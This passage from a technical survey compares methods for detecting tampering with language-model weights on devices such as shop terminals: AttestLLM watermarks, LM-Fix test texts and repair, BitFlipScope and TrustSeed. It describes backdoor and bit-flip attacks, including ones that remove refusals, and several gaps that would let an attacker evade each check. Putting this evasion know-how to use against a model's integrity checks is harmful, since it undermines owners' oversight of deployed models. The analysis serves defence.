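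*Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform*, by Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu, describes an earlier way to embed such a watermark in images. A secret image determines the transform, and some of the transform's coefficients carry a pseudo-random message. Turning the coefficients back into pixels requires rounding to whole numbers, which can damage the message. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by combining and varying the best ones, compensates for the rounding errors.

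The result resembles RADAR's checksums, described in the previous section, but RADAR has to store the checksum it calculates for each group. With a fragile watermark, the owner adjusts the weights until each group's checksum equals a value that the key determines, so the TEE needs to store only the key. If each group carries 16 bits and an alteration scrambles them, the chance that all 16 still match is 1 in 65,536. A very small alteration may not scramble the bits, because the coefficients may still round to the same values.

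Another fragile mark, *DeepiSign* (2021), embeds a secret and its hash in an image network. The checker extracts both, hashes the secret and compares the result with the embedded hash, so it needs no separate reference. The survey also describes a 2020 method that hides the model's own hash in its weights. Inserting the hash changes the weights, so the checker must undo the insertion exactly before hashing the model and comparing the result with the extracted hash.

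Botta and colleagues did not show that NeuNAC protects a generative language model, and adapting it to one would require more than extra memory. A 4-bit weight has only 15 steps between its lowest and highest values, and the smallest possible change is one full step, whereas a 32-bit weight allows millions of smaller changes. The watermark might still do little harm to a 4-bit model, because it would have to change only a few weights in each group, but someone would have to measure the effect on the model's answers.

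The owner of a shop terminal also has less to gain from a fragile watermark. A TEE that reads every weight to check the watermark could instead hash the weights with SHA-256, which detects every change without altering the model.

### How AttestLLM marks a language model

AttestLLM, by Zhang and colleagues, brought watermark attestation to language models with 1 to 15 billion weights. It has the same purpose as DeepAttest but puts the signature in the activations each transformer layer produces, so the TEE has to run a layer to read the signature.

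Each layer carries about 20 bits. The exact number depends on the size of the layer's activations, and the later layers get somewhat fewer because they matter most for the next token. Within a layer, the mark uses 40% of the channels, which are the positions in the list of activations. Zhang and colleagues favour channels with small activations. In layer *i*, the probability for channel *c* is

*p*(*i*, *c*) = (1 / |*A*(*i*, *c*)|) / (sum of 1 / |*A*(*i*, *c*′)| over all channels *c*′),

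where |*A*(*i*, *c*)| is the size of the channel's activation. If a layer had just two channels, with activations of 1 and 4, their probabilities would be 80% and 20%. Since a few very large activations often have a strong effect on a language model's output, this choice should limit the damage from marking.

To insert the signature, Zhang and colleagues run the model on a secret set of trigger texts. A secret projection matrix turns each layer's activations into a predicted signature, and training reduces

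‖predicted signature − chosen signature‖ + 0.001 × ‖new weights − original weights‖².

The second term keeps the weights close to their original values. Training adjusts the projection matrix as well as the weights, so the weights need to change less, and every new model needs its own matrix in the TEE.

Quantisation can then damage the signature, because it rounds the weights and so changes the activations. Ordinary training cannot repair this, since quantised weights can only move in whole steps. Zhang and colleagues instead pick 100 weights and shift them along a random direction, first forwards by μ and then backwards by μ. They measure the loss both times and estimate the slope as

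(*L*₊ − *L*₋) / 2μ.

If μ is 2 and the losses are 0.30 forwards and 0.38 backwards, the slope is −0.02, so moving the weights forwards should bring the signature closer to its target. The method repeats this 40 times for each layer.

They tested whether both stages are necessary on Llama 3 1B.

| When they inserted the mark | Signature bits read correctly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation only | 97.19% | 10.26 |
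| After quantisation only | 100% | 10.84 |
| Both | 100% | 9.91 |

The first row would be a serious problem in use, because AttestLLM stops the model if a single bit in a sampled layer is wrong, so a genuine model that averaged 97% would soon fail. Marking only after quantisation gives a readable signature but makes the model worse at predicting text. The paper labels these as 4-bit results, but an unmarked 4-bit copy had a perplexity of 10.84 in the main experiment. The 9.91 is close to that experiment's 8-bit result, so the label may be wrong.

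### Reading the signature on the device

Zhang and colleagues tested attestation on an Arm device with Android 13 and 16 GB of memory. Their TEE is a protected virtual machine. A hypervisor, a small program with more privileges than Android, prevents Android from reading or changing the virtual machine's memory. They gave the virtual machine 512 MB, far more than a typical TrustZone TEE has. A layer of Llama 3 8B takes up about 109 MB with 4-bit weights and 218 MB with 8-bit weights, so the TEE can hold at least two layers at once.

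After every 100 tokens, AttestLLM chooses a few layers at random and copies their weights into the TEE. The TEE also decrypts the trigger texts. To test layer 20, it starts from a stored copy of the activations that layers 1 to 19 should produce, so it doesn't have to run those layers. It runs layer 20 on these activations, applies the secret matrix, and compares the resulting bits with the signature.

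This lets the TEE check several layers in parallel and stop at the first mismatch. The stored activations also isolate each layer, so damage in layer 5 does not affect the test of layer 20. AttestLLM can therefore detect an altered layer only when it samples that layer.

### Loss of quality and running costs

Marking barely affected the models' performance. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 with 15 billion. In the 4-bit versions, average perplexity rose by 0.62% and average accuracy on four language tests fell by 0.09%. The largest increase in perplexity was on Qwen3 4B, from 14.88 to 15.07. For the 8-bit versions, Zhang and colleagues report losses of 0.07% and 0.15%, but their figures show that both averages improved slightly. Differences this small are probably due more to chance than to the mark.

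The average extra time per token is 19.6% for 4-bit models and 16.8% for 8-bit models in one version of the paper, and 9.3% and 8.3% in another. In the version with the higher figures, energy use rose by 14.5% and 13.7%. Even these increases are far smaller than those from running the whole model inside the TEE. Most of the time goes into running the layers and decoding their signatures, while copying and decryption take about a tenth.

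The owner can reduce the extra time that checking takes by checking less often or sampling fewer layers, but this raises the chance of missing an alteration. Overlapping the copying with the calculation saves time without raising that chance. On the 8-bit Qwen3 4B, it cut the extra time from 17.8% to 13.9%.

### Replaced models and altered layers

In their main replacement test, Zhang and colleagues swapped a marked 8-bit Llama 3 8B for a version trained on the output of another language model, DeepSeek-R1. All of the signature bits matched in the marked model, and 78.47% matched in the replacement. AttestLLM requires every bit to match, so it rejected the replacement.

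A more sophisticated thief might try to forge a signature in the replacement model. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would fail because the TEE keeps the real signature and the projection matrix secret. They also assume the adversary doesn't know the genuine model's weights, whereas TrustSeed's attacker may have a clean copy. An attacker with both a clean copy and control of the normal world could try to give the TEE clean layers while the device runs altered ones.

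They also calculated how often an attacker who alters two layers would escape detection, using the sampling formula from the previous section with layers in place of blocks. A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten rounds, so they raised the chance of evading one round to the tenth power. If an attacker alters one of Qwen3's 36 layers and each round samples four, the chance of escaping is (8/9)¹⁰, or 31%. The table shows the results for their settings and adds the cases of one and four altered layers.

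| Model | Layers | Sampled per round | Evasion, 1 altered | Evasion, 2 altered | Evasion, 4 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 16 | 2 | 26% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 28 | 2 | 48% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4 | 26% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | 36 | 4 | 31% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 15B | 40 | 6 | 20% | 4% | 0.1% |

An attacker who alters fewer layers is much more likely to escape detection. On Qwen3, the chance of getting through the conversation is less than 1% with four altered layers but almost one in three with a single altered layer. Many of the bit-flip attacks described earlier need only one layer. After 40 rounds, or 4,000 tokens, the chance for a single layer also falls below 1%. A busy terminal might generate that much in an hour, so sampling alone would not protect such an attacker for long.

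### When the alteration is small

These percentages assume that an altered layer always fails when the TEE tests it, which is reasonable for a layer from another model. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing a single flipped bit, and their replacement test suggests that a small change would often pass.

The DeepSeek-trained model differed from the original throughout, yet nearly four-fifths of the signature bits came out right. Guessing would give about half. The projection matrix probably still worked fairly well because related models produce similar activations. If the bits were independent, a layer with 20 of them would pass by luck with probability

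0.7847²⁰ ≈ 0.8%.

Four such layers would almost never all pass, so AttestLLM can reliably reject a replaced model. But one flipped bit changes a layer's activations far less than retraining the whole model does. If any reading above 0.5 counts as a 1, a flip that lowers a reading from 0.96 to 0.91 does not change the signature.

Repeating the test does not help in that case. The TEE runs the layer on the same stored activations every time, so an alteration that leaves all 20 bits readable once will do so in every later round. Let *s* be the share of an attacker's possible alterations that leave the signature readable. With one altered layer in Qwen3, the evasion probability after *R* rounds is

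*s* + (1 − *s*)(8/9)^*R*.

Nobody has published a value for *s*. If *s* were 90%, the evasion probability would be 93% after ten rounds and would never fall below 90%.

Some weights may not affect the signature. The last matrix in a transformer layer has a separate row of weights for each output channel. If the signature depends only on the 40% of channels that carry the mark, an attacker can alter any row for the other 60% without changing the signature. In Llama 3 8B, those rows contain about 35 million weights per layer, or 16% of the layer.

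AttestLLM also samples only the transformer layers, so it leaves out the final matrix that turns activations into token scores, which has about 525 million weights in Llama 3 8B. In their BitHydra attack, Yan and colleagues flipped a single bit in this matrix to make the model keep generating text until it reached its length limit.

An owner who has already copied a layer into the TEE could hash it there instead. Four 4-bit layers of Llama 3 8B are 436 MB, which a core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash in roughly half a second. On a device that generates five tokens per second, 100 tokens take 20 seconds, and AttestLLM's 19.6% overhead would add about four seconds. Hashing would probably be faster and would detect any flipped bit in the sampled layers with near certainty. The TEE would need only 32 bytes of reference data per layer, or about 1 KB for the whole model, in place of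 the trigger texts, stored activations and projection matrices.

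## Fixed test inputs, and repair after a mismatch

AttestLLM has to retrain a model before checking it. The owner can avoid retraining by running the unmarked model on a chosen input before delivery and storing the result. Changing a weight later usually changes the activations that depend on it, so the same input no longer gives the stored result. How many alterations this detects depends on the input and on how much of the result the checker can see.

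### Test images for classifiers

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) introduced sensitive-sample fingerprinting for customers who run an image classifier in someone else's cloud. These customers can send images and read the answers, but they cannot trust the host to hash the weights honestly.

He and colleagues start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels slightly to increase

*S* = sum of (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*w*)² over all outputs *f*ᵢ and weights *w*.

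A high *S* means a small change to a weight has a large effect on the outputs. The calculation counts only weights in the last layer, but it doesn't assume which of those an attacker will change. He and colleagues chose that layer because every attack they knew of altered it. BadEdit doesn't alter the last layer, but a change in an earlier layer can still affect the output.

A single test image misses some weight changes, because each weight multiplies the activation of one neuron, and if that activation is zero, changing the weight has no effect on the output. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of images that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons they wanted to activate.

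On a face recogniser with a backdoor, one test image revealed the alteration 94.1% of the time and two revealed it 99.8%, even though the customer saw only the most likely label. On a traffic-sign classifier that an attacker had altered to misread stop signs, two of these test images almost always revealed the change, while two ordinary images revealed it 10.6% of the time.

*AID* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) uses test images called edge-points. According to *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024), the classifier gives all classes nearly equal scores on these images. They therefore lie close to a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. For example, raising the "dog" score by 0.02 changes the label if "cat" scores 5.01 and "dog" 5.00, but not if they score 9 and 2. At most four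 edge-points were enough to detect eight kinds of alteration, with no false alarms.

Bai and colleagues found that tying more classes improves detection. With one test image, they detected 35.7% of alterations of one subtle kind when two classes were tied and 65.2% when all ten were. But in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) showed that, for image classifiers, an unusually sensitive input can also be easier to recognise. A dishonest host that recognises the input can answer it from an unaltered copy of the model.

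### Why text needs a different test

These methods don't transfer directly to text. One can adjust an image in tiny steps to bring it closer to a decision boundary, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, and replacing one can change the model's scores abruptly. A language model also often samples its next token at random, so a different token doesn't prove that the weights have changed. Once one token differs, all the later ones may too.

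*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score as the first token of the answer. The sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among tokens. When it is close to zero, even a small change to the weights can break the tie and change which token the model produces.

A customer who sees only the generated text needs such ties, but the owner of a shop terminal doesn't, because software on the device can read the scores directly. It can detect a change in a score from 5.01 to 5.02 even if the model still picks the same token.

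### LM-Fix: one token from a fixed text

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) use this extra access to look for bit flips. Before deployment, they run the clean model on a fixed test text, usually 200 tokens long, and have it generate one token. They store the model's final tensor (its last array of numbers before sampling) as a reference for later checks on the device.

1. The model writes its reply to a customer, but the device holds the reply back.
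2. The device runs the test text through the same model and captures the final tensor.
3. If every number matches the reference, the device delivers the reply. Otherwise, it starts a repair and then answers the customer's prompt again.

A flipped bit normally stays flipped, so a test run afterward can detect a flip that happened while the model was generating the reply. The test can also detect errors in the processor's cache or arithmetic, which a hash of the weights in main memory would miss.

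The comparison requires an exact match, so it assumes the same hardware and software always give the same numbers. A reference computed on another machine may differ slightly even if the weights are identical.

Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the reference takes up less than 1 KB. The full list of token scores from Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 entries and would not fit in that space, so they may have stored a digest of it. A digest would work just as well for an exact comparison.

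They tested ten models by flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. The table shows how often they detected the flip and how much longer each reply took with a 200-token test. The two-flip column is calculated by assuming that the test detects each flip independently.

| Model | Format | One flip, 200 tokens | One flip, 1,000 tokens | Two flips, 200 tokens (calculated) | Extra time, 200 tokens |
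|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | FP32 | 96.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | FP16 | 95.1% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | FP8 | 97.1% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Phi-4 mini | INT8 | 99.8% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | BF16 | 91.4% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B | FP32 | 93.7% | 98.0% | 99.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BF16 | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
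| Gemma 2 9B | FP16 | 93.3% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | FP16 | 91.1% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| QwQ 30B | FP8 | 95.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 2.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94% for single flips. The average across the ten models is that high, but five of them fall below 94%. For several flips at once, Tahmasivand and colleagues report detection close to 100%, which fits the calculation.

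Detection improves with longer texts because each token produces different activations, giving a faulty weight another chance to affect the result. With a single token, detection ranged from 8% to 48%. With 1,000 tokens, it reached at least 96.8% on every model, but the extra time rose to between 3.5% and 28.9%.

The test could add proportionally more time than it did in these measurements, which Tahmasivand and colleagues describe as a worst case because they ran the test after every prompt. They compared the test with replies of up to 200 tokens. The test takes the same time however short the reply is, so with 50-token replies, the 7.7% would become roughly 30%. They also used an A100, a data-centre card that can process all 200 test tokens in parallel, and the test could take proportionally longer on a phone.

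The device can run the test every few minutes instead. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider longer intervals safe because Rowhammer is slow, and cite the GPUHammer experiments, which took 30 hours per memory bank. The 2026 attacks weaken that argument, since an attacker who has already found the weak cells can use them in seconds.

### Flips that leave the test result unchanged

Most of the flips that LM-Fix missed were in the low-order bits of a weight. The effect of such a flip can disappear when the processor rounds an activation. BF16 values near 3 are about 0.016 apart. Suppose a flip in the last bit changes a weight of 0.02 by 0.00012. If the weight multiplies an activation of 1, a sum of 3 becomes 3.00012, which rounds back to 3, so the next layer receives the same number as before.

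On another input, the same weight might multiply an activation of 100. The sum is then off by 0.012, and 3.012 rounds to 3.016. A flip that has no effect on the test text can therefore affect a customer's conversation.

Tahmasivand and colleagues call the missed flips "Silent Safe Bit-Flips" and found that they did not meaningfully change the models' perplexity. This is good evidence that most missed flips do little harm on ordinary text. A low-order flip usually changes a weight by less than one per cent. But perplexity is an average, so a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged.

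A fixed text also never uses some of the weights. Llama 3.1 8B turns each token into numbers by looking up a row in an embedding table, which has 4,096 weights for each of about 128,000 tokens. A 200-token text reads at most 200 of those rows. An attacker could rewrite the row for a rare word, and the final tensor would stay exactly the same because the test text doesn't contain that word. (Some smaller models reuse the table to score the next token, which makes such a change much easier to detect.)

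The table holds about 6.5% of the model's weights. If the 500,000 flips had been spread evenly over all the weights, even the 1,000-token test would have missed about 6.5% of them. The reported figure is 1.9%, so the flips must have largely avoided the table, and the published detection rates don't measure this gap. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar gap, since a test can miss changes in experts that the router doesn't pick for the test text.

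With 500,000 trials, each detection rate is uncertain by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The rates are reliable for random flips of the kind tested, but an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested PrisonBreak and another attack that removes a model's refusals, with 5 to 25 flips, and detected every case. They ran these attacks on only one model, the FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, and neither attack was designed to avoid the test.

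### When the attacker knows the test

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object that an attacker can adapt to LM-Fix's single fixed test text, which may not activate every neuron. They don't test this, but experiments on image classifiers support it. Bai and colleagues had an attacker alter a classifier while training it to keep its original labels on 1,000 known test images. Detection fell to zero with those images, but fell by only about 10% with test images the attacker had not seen.

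LM-Fix is harder to deceive this way because the attacker has to preserve an exact list of numbers, not just a label. But an attacker can rewrite a row of the embedding table that the test inputs don't use, which preserves the list without any training.

Larger edits may also escape the test. As explained for BadEdit, an edit has no effect on a key that is perpendicular to it. Each of the test's 200 tokens produces one key in a given layer, and a key in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 numbers, so the attacker has to avoid at most 200 of 14,336 independent directions. Rounding the edited weights would leave small errors that the test might detect, and nobody has reported trying such an edit against LM-Fix. The objection is still sound for an attacker who knows the text and can change any weight, but it is much weaker for one who depends on whichever memory cells happen to be weak.

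An attacker who controls the terminal's operating system can more easily record the correct tensor once and return it at every check. LM-Fix is built to detect memory faults and has no defence against this.

The verifier could send a new text in each round and compute the expected tensor from the reference model. This would stop simple replay and gradually cover more of the weights. If each text contained 200 tokens not used in earlier texts, 642 rounds would cover the whole embedding table. An attacker with a clean copy of the model could still compute each answer, which is why TrustSeed adds secret weight changes to the challenge.

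### Repairing individual weights

When the tensor doesn't match, LM-Fix first clears the processor's cache and runs the test again. If the mismatch remains, it runs the model on the test text once more and compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layers.

Within a layer, each output of a weight matrix depends on one row of weights, so a wrong output identifies a faulty row. LM-Fix then rotates the matrix by 90 degrees, which turns its columns into rows, and repeats the test. The faulty weights lie where the suspect rows and columns cross. Two faulty weights in different rows and columns give four crossings, which is harmless because the repair calculates the right value for all four.

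The calculation uses outputs that the owner stored while the model was clean. Suppose a row originally held the weights 7, 3 and 5. For the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), the stored outputs are 15 and 18. If the search finds that the first two weights are faulty, the device replaces them with unknowns *a* and *b*:

*a* + *b* + 5 = 15

*a* + 2*b* + 5 = 18.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *b* = 3, so *a* = 7.

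Rounding in floating-point arithmetic could make the repaired weights slightly wrong, so LM-Fix treats each weight's bits as an integer. For example, the FP16 number 1.0 has the bits 0011110000000000, which as an integer is 15,360. Integer arithmetic is exact, so the repair restores every bit.

Each stored input provides one equation per row, so the number of stored inputs limits how many unknown weights the device can solve for. Tahmasivand and colleagues store enough to repair up to 50 weights per layer. The stored data takes 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, or 76 to 200 MB for a 4 GB model. This size makes sense because the device stores 50 outputs for a row of 4,096 weights, which is 1.2% as many numbers, and each output needs more bits than a weight.

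Karamat and colleagues also object that the method treats nonlinear layers as linear. This objection is fairly weak, because LM-Fix applies its equations to matrices that act linearly on their inputs, and these contain nearly all of a transformer's weights.

The limit of 50 weights is enough for most of the bit-flip attacks described earlier, but not for BadEdit, which changes millions of weights per layer. The stored outputs also need protection, because they are too large for a typical TrustZone TEE and would have to be kept in ordinary memory. An attacker who could alter them there could make the repair write the attacker's own values into the model. To prevent this, the TEE could keep a digest of the stored outputs and check them against it before each repair.

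### Locating a fault with BitFlipScope

Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope to find the damaged part of a model once somebody suspects a fault. With a clean reference model, they run both models on the same inputs and compare the activations after each transformer layer. They measure the difference as

*d* = 1 − cos(clean activations, faulty activations),

which is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The first layer where *d* rises above the level of ordinary numerical noise is the first suspect, and further sharp rises can reveal others. The same comparison inside that layer shows whether the fault is in the attention or the feed-forward part. They then hash the weight matrices there and compare individual weights only in a matrix whose hash doesn't match.

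They injected single bit flips into four layers each of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and located every flip. Copying the clean matrix back restored the original accuracy each time.

For a model with 16 layers, Karamat and colleagues count about 16.8 million comparisons, against 1.88 billion for comparing every weight. This overstates the saving, because they count hashing a matrix of 16.8 million weights as one operation and leave out the work of running both models, which requires reading almost all of the models' weights. If the owner has already stored a digest for each matrix, the device can instead hash all 112 matrices. This takes one pass over the weights, needs no clean model on the device, and finds flips too small to show in the activations.

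BitFlipScope can also work without a reference. A transformer layer adds its own contribution *F*(*h*) to the activations *h* that it receives. Karamat and colleagues multiply this contribution by a factor α, so that the layer's output becomes

*h* + α*F*(*h*).

The method tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 in each layer and measures the change in the model's loss on 256 exam questions. The loss changes little in a healthy layer, but in a badly damaged one it rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1. The method adds up the sizes of these changes and flags a layer whose total is far from the median.

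This identified the damaged layer in all eight single-fault tests, and both damaged layers when two were faulty at once. It raised no false alarm on a clean Llama 3.2 3B. Without clean weights to copy, Karamat and colleagues then switched off the faulty layer's contribution.

| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | After the flip | With the faulty layer switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
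| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

The faults in these tests were unusually easy to find because Karamat and colleagues used the GenBFA method to pick bits that would do severe damage. A backdoor that barely affects the loss on ordinary questions would probably not be noticed. The repaired models were still 10 and 13 percentage points worse than the originals. A weaker model may be better than none for a device that has lost contact with its owner, but a company with a reference model has better options.

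### Reloading a signed copy

The simplest repair is to reload the whole model from a signed file. This replaces every weight, including altered ones that no test has found. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that LM-Fix's repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading, which matters most when a device has to download the model. Reading 4 GB from local storage at 1 GB per second takes four seconds, but downloading it over a 20-megabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

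Karamat and colleagues give further reasons to avoid a full reload. Moving a large model can overload storage and networks, and the saved copy may itself be damaged or split into incremental pieces. These problems are more serious for a very large model on a server than for a 4 GB model on a terminal. If the saved copy is damaged, checking its signature reveals this before anyone uses it.

| Repair | What the device needs | What it restores |
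|---|---|---|
| LM-Fix | Stored outputs, 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory | Up to 50 located weights per layer, exactly |
| BitFlipScope with a reference | The clean model | Located weights, exactly |
| BitFlipScope without a reference | Test questions with known answers | Part of the lost accuracy |
| Full reload | A signed copy, stored locally or downloaded | Every weight, exactly |

If the terminal has a signed copy in local storage, it can also reload only the damaged layers, which the hash tree described earlier identifies. A 4-bit layer of Llama 3 8B is about 109 MB and takes around a tenth of a second to read. Reloading would undo BadEdit's changes as easily as it would undo a single bit flip. LM-Fix's equations are more useful on a device that has a slow connection and no room for a second copy.

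After any reload, the TEE should hash the new weights in memory, because an attacker who controls the operating system could have loaded something else. Repairing a weight in place leaves it in the same weak memory cell, where the attacker can flip it again. Reloading the model at a different physical address makes this harder.

LM-Fix alerts an administrator only when faults persist after a repair. A shop terminal should report every mismatch and record which bits changed before it restores them, because the repair destroys that evidence. A few scattered flips in weak cells would suggest a memory fault or Rowhammer, while millions of changes in three matrices would mean somebody could write to the model directly.

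## Running the model under secret random weight changes

An attacker with a clean copy of the model can compute the right answer even if the verifier sends a new test text in every round. TrustSeed, which Alsharkawy and colleagues presented at the DATE conference in Verona in April 2026, therefore changes the model as well as the input. In every round, the TEE alters a few hundred weights in a way that only it and the verifier know, so a clean copy without those changes gives the wrong answer.

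### One round of TrustSeed

1. The verifier picks a random token and a random seed and sends them to the TEE over an encrypted connection. The seed is a number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.
2. The TEE uses this sequence to select weights throughout the model and temporarily changes them. The verifier makes the same changes to its reference model.
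3. The device runs the altered model once on the token, and the verifier does the same on its server.
4. The TEE joins the last layer's activations to the output distribution, hashes them together, signs the digest and returns it.
5. The verifier compares this digest with its own, while the TEE uses the seed again to undo the changes.

The terminal has to hold back customers' requests during a round, because any answer it computed then would come from the altered weights.

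Hashing the output distribution extends the check to the final matrix, which AttestLLM leaves out and BitHydra attacks. The distribution has an entry for every token, so every row of the matrix contributes to the digest.

The verifier must run a separate inference for each terminal in every round, because each seed produces a different model. A server can easily handle 500 single-token inferences a day. The two machines' results must also match bit for bit, which is hard to achieve.

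### Why the changes are relative

Alsharkawy and colleagues call the changes relative, meaning that a weight's new value depends on its old one, but they don't give a formula. Suppose a bit flip has turned a weight of 0.02 into −0.48, and the seed selects that weight.

| What the TEE and verifier do | Verifier's weight | Device's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Add 0.1 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
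| Multiply it by 1.5 | 0.03 | −0.72 |

Adding to the weight or multiplying it preserves a difference between the two models, whereas setting it to a fixed value would hide the tampering for that round.

The coincidence is rare. If the seed selects 700 of GPT-2 Medium's 355 million weights, it has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of including any particular one. The more practical advantage of relative changes is that the TEE can use the seed to undo them, without storing the original weights.

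### Whether the weights come back exactly

Undoing a change to a weight may not restore its exact value, because computers round. For example, in a number format that keeps three significant digits, adding 1 to a weight of 0.0204 gives 1.0204, which rounds to 1.02. Subtracting 1 then leaves 0.02, so the weight has lost its last digit.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOCheck*, describe the same problem in MeZO, a memory-saving way to fine-tune language models. MeZO also generates random changes from a seed, adds them to the weights, runs the model and then subtracts them. Because the processor rounds every addition, the weights come back slightly different. Sun and colleagues replayed a 16-bit training run with and without these cancelling additions and subtractions. The difference between the two sets of weights grew at each comparison, from 200 to 800 training steps.

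Rounding errors would build up far more slowly in TrustSeed than in MeZO, because TrustSeed changes a few hundred weights per round while MeZO changes every weight at every step. But TrustSeed compares digests, so a single badly restored weight could make an untampered terminal fail the next round. The verifier could copy the rounding errors into its reference, but then it would need a separate reference for every terminal. Rounding could also erase evidence of tampering, since in the three-digit format an original weight of 0.0204 and an altered one of 0.0203 would both be restored as 0.02.

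The TEE can avoid all this by saving the original values before it changes them. Saving 700 four-byte weights takes 2.8 KB, which fits even in a TEE with tens of kilobytes of memory. The TEE could also use changes that reverse exactly, such as switching a weight's sign, or adding to an 8-bit integer and letting it wrap around from 127 to −128. The TrustSeed paper describes using the seed to revert the changes but does not specify the number format or the operation, so it is unclear whether this restores the weights exactly.

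### The attacks it detected

Alsharkawy and colleagues reproduced three kinds of attack. For the bit flips, they scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, computed from 30 samples, and flipped the top bit of the highest-scoring weights. For the backdoors, they fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and used BadEdit on a third model.

| Attack | Model | What changed | Effect |
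|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | RoBERTa | 3 bits | Accuracy on sentiment fell from 94% to 50% |
| Bit flip | GPT-2 Medium | 1 bit | Perplexity rose from 37.7 to 7.32 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium | Weights throughout the model | 100% attack success rate |
| BadEdit | GPT-2 XL | 2% of the weights | 100% attack success rate |

The sentiment task has only two answers, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The damaged GPT-2 Medium did far worse than guessing. Its perplexity was far above the value of about 50,000 that a model would get by giving equal probability to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so it must have given nearly all the probability to wrong tokens.

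TrustSeed detected every attack, including the BadEdit backdoor, which barely changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Some of BadEdit's millions of weight changes will almost certainly affect the last activations, and any difference there changes the digest that TrustSeed compares.

These were fairly easy cases, though, because the bit flips wrecked the models and the backdoors changed many weights. Alsharkawy and colleagues did not test a backdoor made from a few flips, or an attacker who chose weights that the check is likely to miss. They also don't report how many times they ran the check against each attack.

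### One random flip

The paper's abstract describes TrustSeed as "reliably detecting even single-bit alterations". That is consistent with the GPT-2 Medium attack, which flipped one of the most damaging bits available, but not with the paper's test of random flips.

In that test, Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped the top bit of one to ten randomly chosen weights in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They detected a single flip about 70% of the time and seven flips every time. They ran it without the secret weight changes, so it measures how sensitive the outputs are to bit flips, not how well the complete protocol works.

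The two results are consistent. If each flip has a 30% chance of escaping, independently of the others, the chance that seven all escape is

0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The expected number of misses in 1,000 trials is 0.2, so seeing none is unsurprising. The same calculation gives 91% detection for two flips and 97% for three.

Seven rounds are not as good as seven flips, because every round tests the same flip, while seven flips land in seven different places. Another round may reveal a flip that was missed because of an unlucky token, but it helps little if the check hardly ever uses the flipped weight.

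The embedding table may explain many of the misses, because an input reads only the rows for its own tokens. In the base version of RoBERTa, the table holds 31% of the weights, and a sentiment classifier doesn't reuse it to produce its output. Random flips in unread rows would account for nearly all of the 30%. This is a guess, because Alsharkawy and colleagues don't say which version they used or where the missed flips were.

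Random tokens eventually reach every row of the embedding table. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 rows, so with one random token per hourly round, reaching a particular row would take nearly 15 years on average. With 200 per round, it would take about 27 days.

### What a single token cannot test

A one-token input also leaves a larger and more permanent gap, which follows from how attention works. The TrustSeed paper doesn't discuss this gap, and no published experiment demonstrates it on TrustSeed.

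An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activations *x*, using three weight matrices:

*q* = *W*_Q *x*, *k* = *W*_K *x*, *v* = *W*_V *x*.

To decide how much token *j* influences token *i*, the layer computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ from the query of *i* and the key of *j*. It then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token *j* = e^(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (sum of e^(*s*ᵢₘ) over all tokens *m* that *i* can see).

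The layer's output for token *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. If the input contains exactly one token, the sum has one term, and the share is

e^(*s*) / e^(*s*) = 1

whatever the score is. The output therefore depends on *W*_V but not on *W*_Q or *W*_K. An attacker can rewrite the query and key matrices in every layer, and the last activations and the output distribution will stay exactly the same. The exception is a change so extreme that a score becomes infinite or NaN, which would spread to the output.

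| Model | Query and key weights | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50 million | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | 246 million | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 671 million | 8% |

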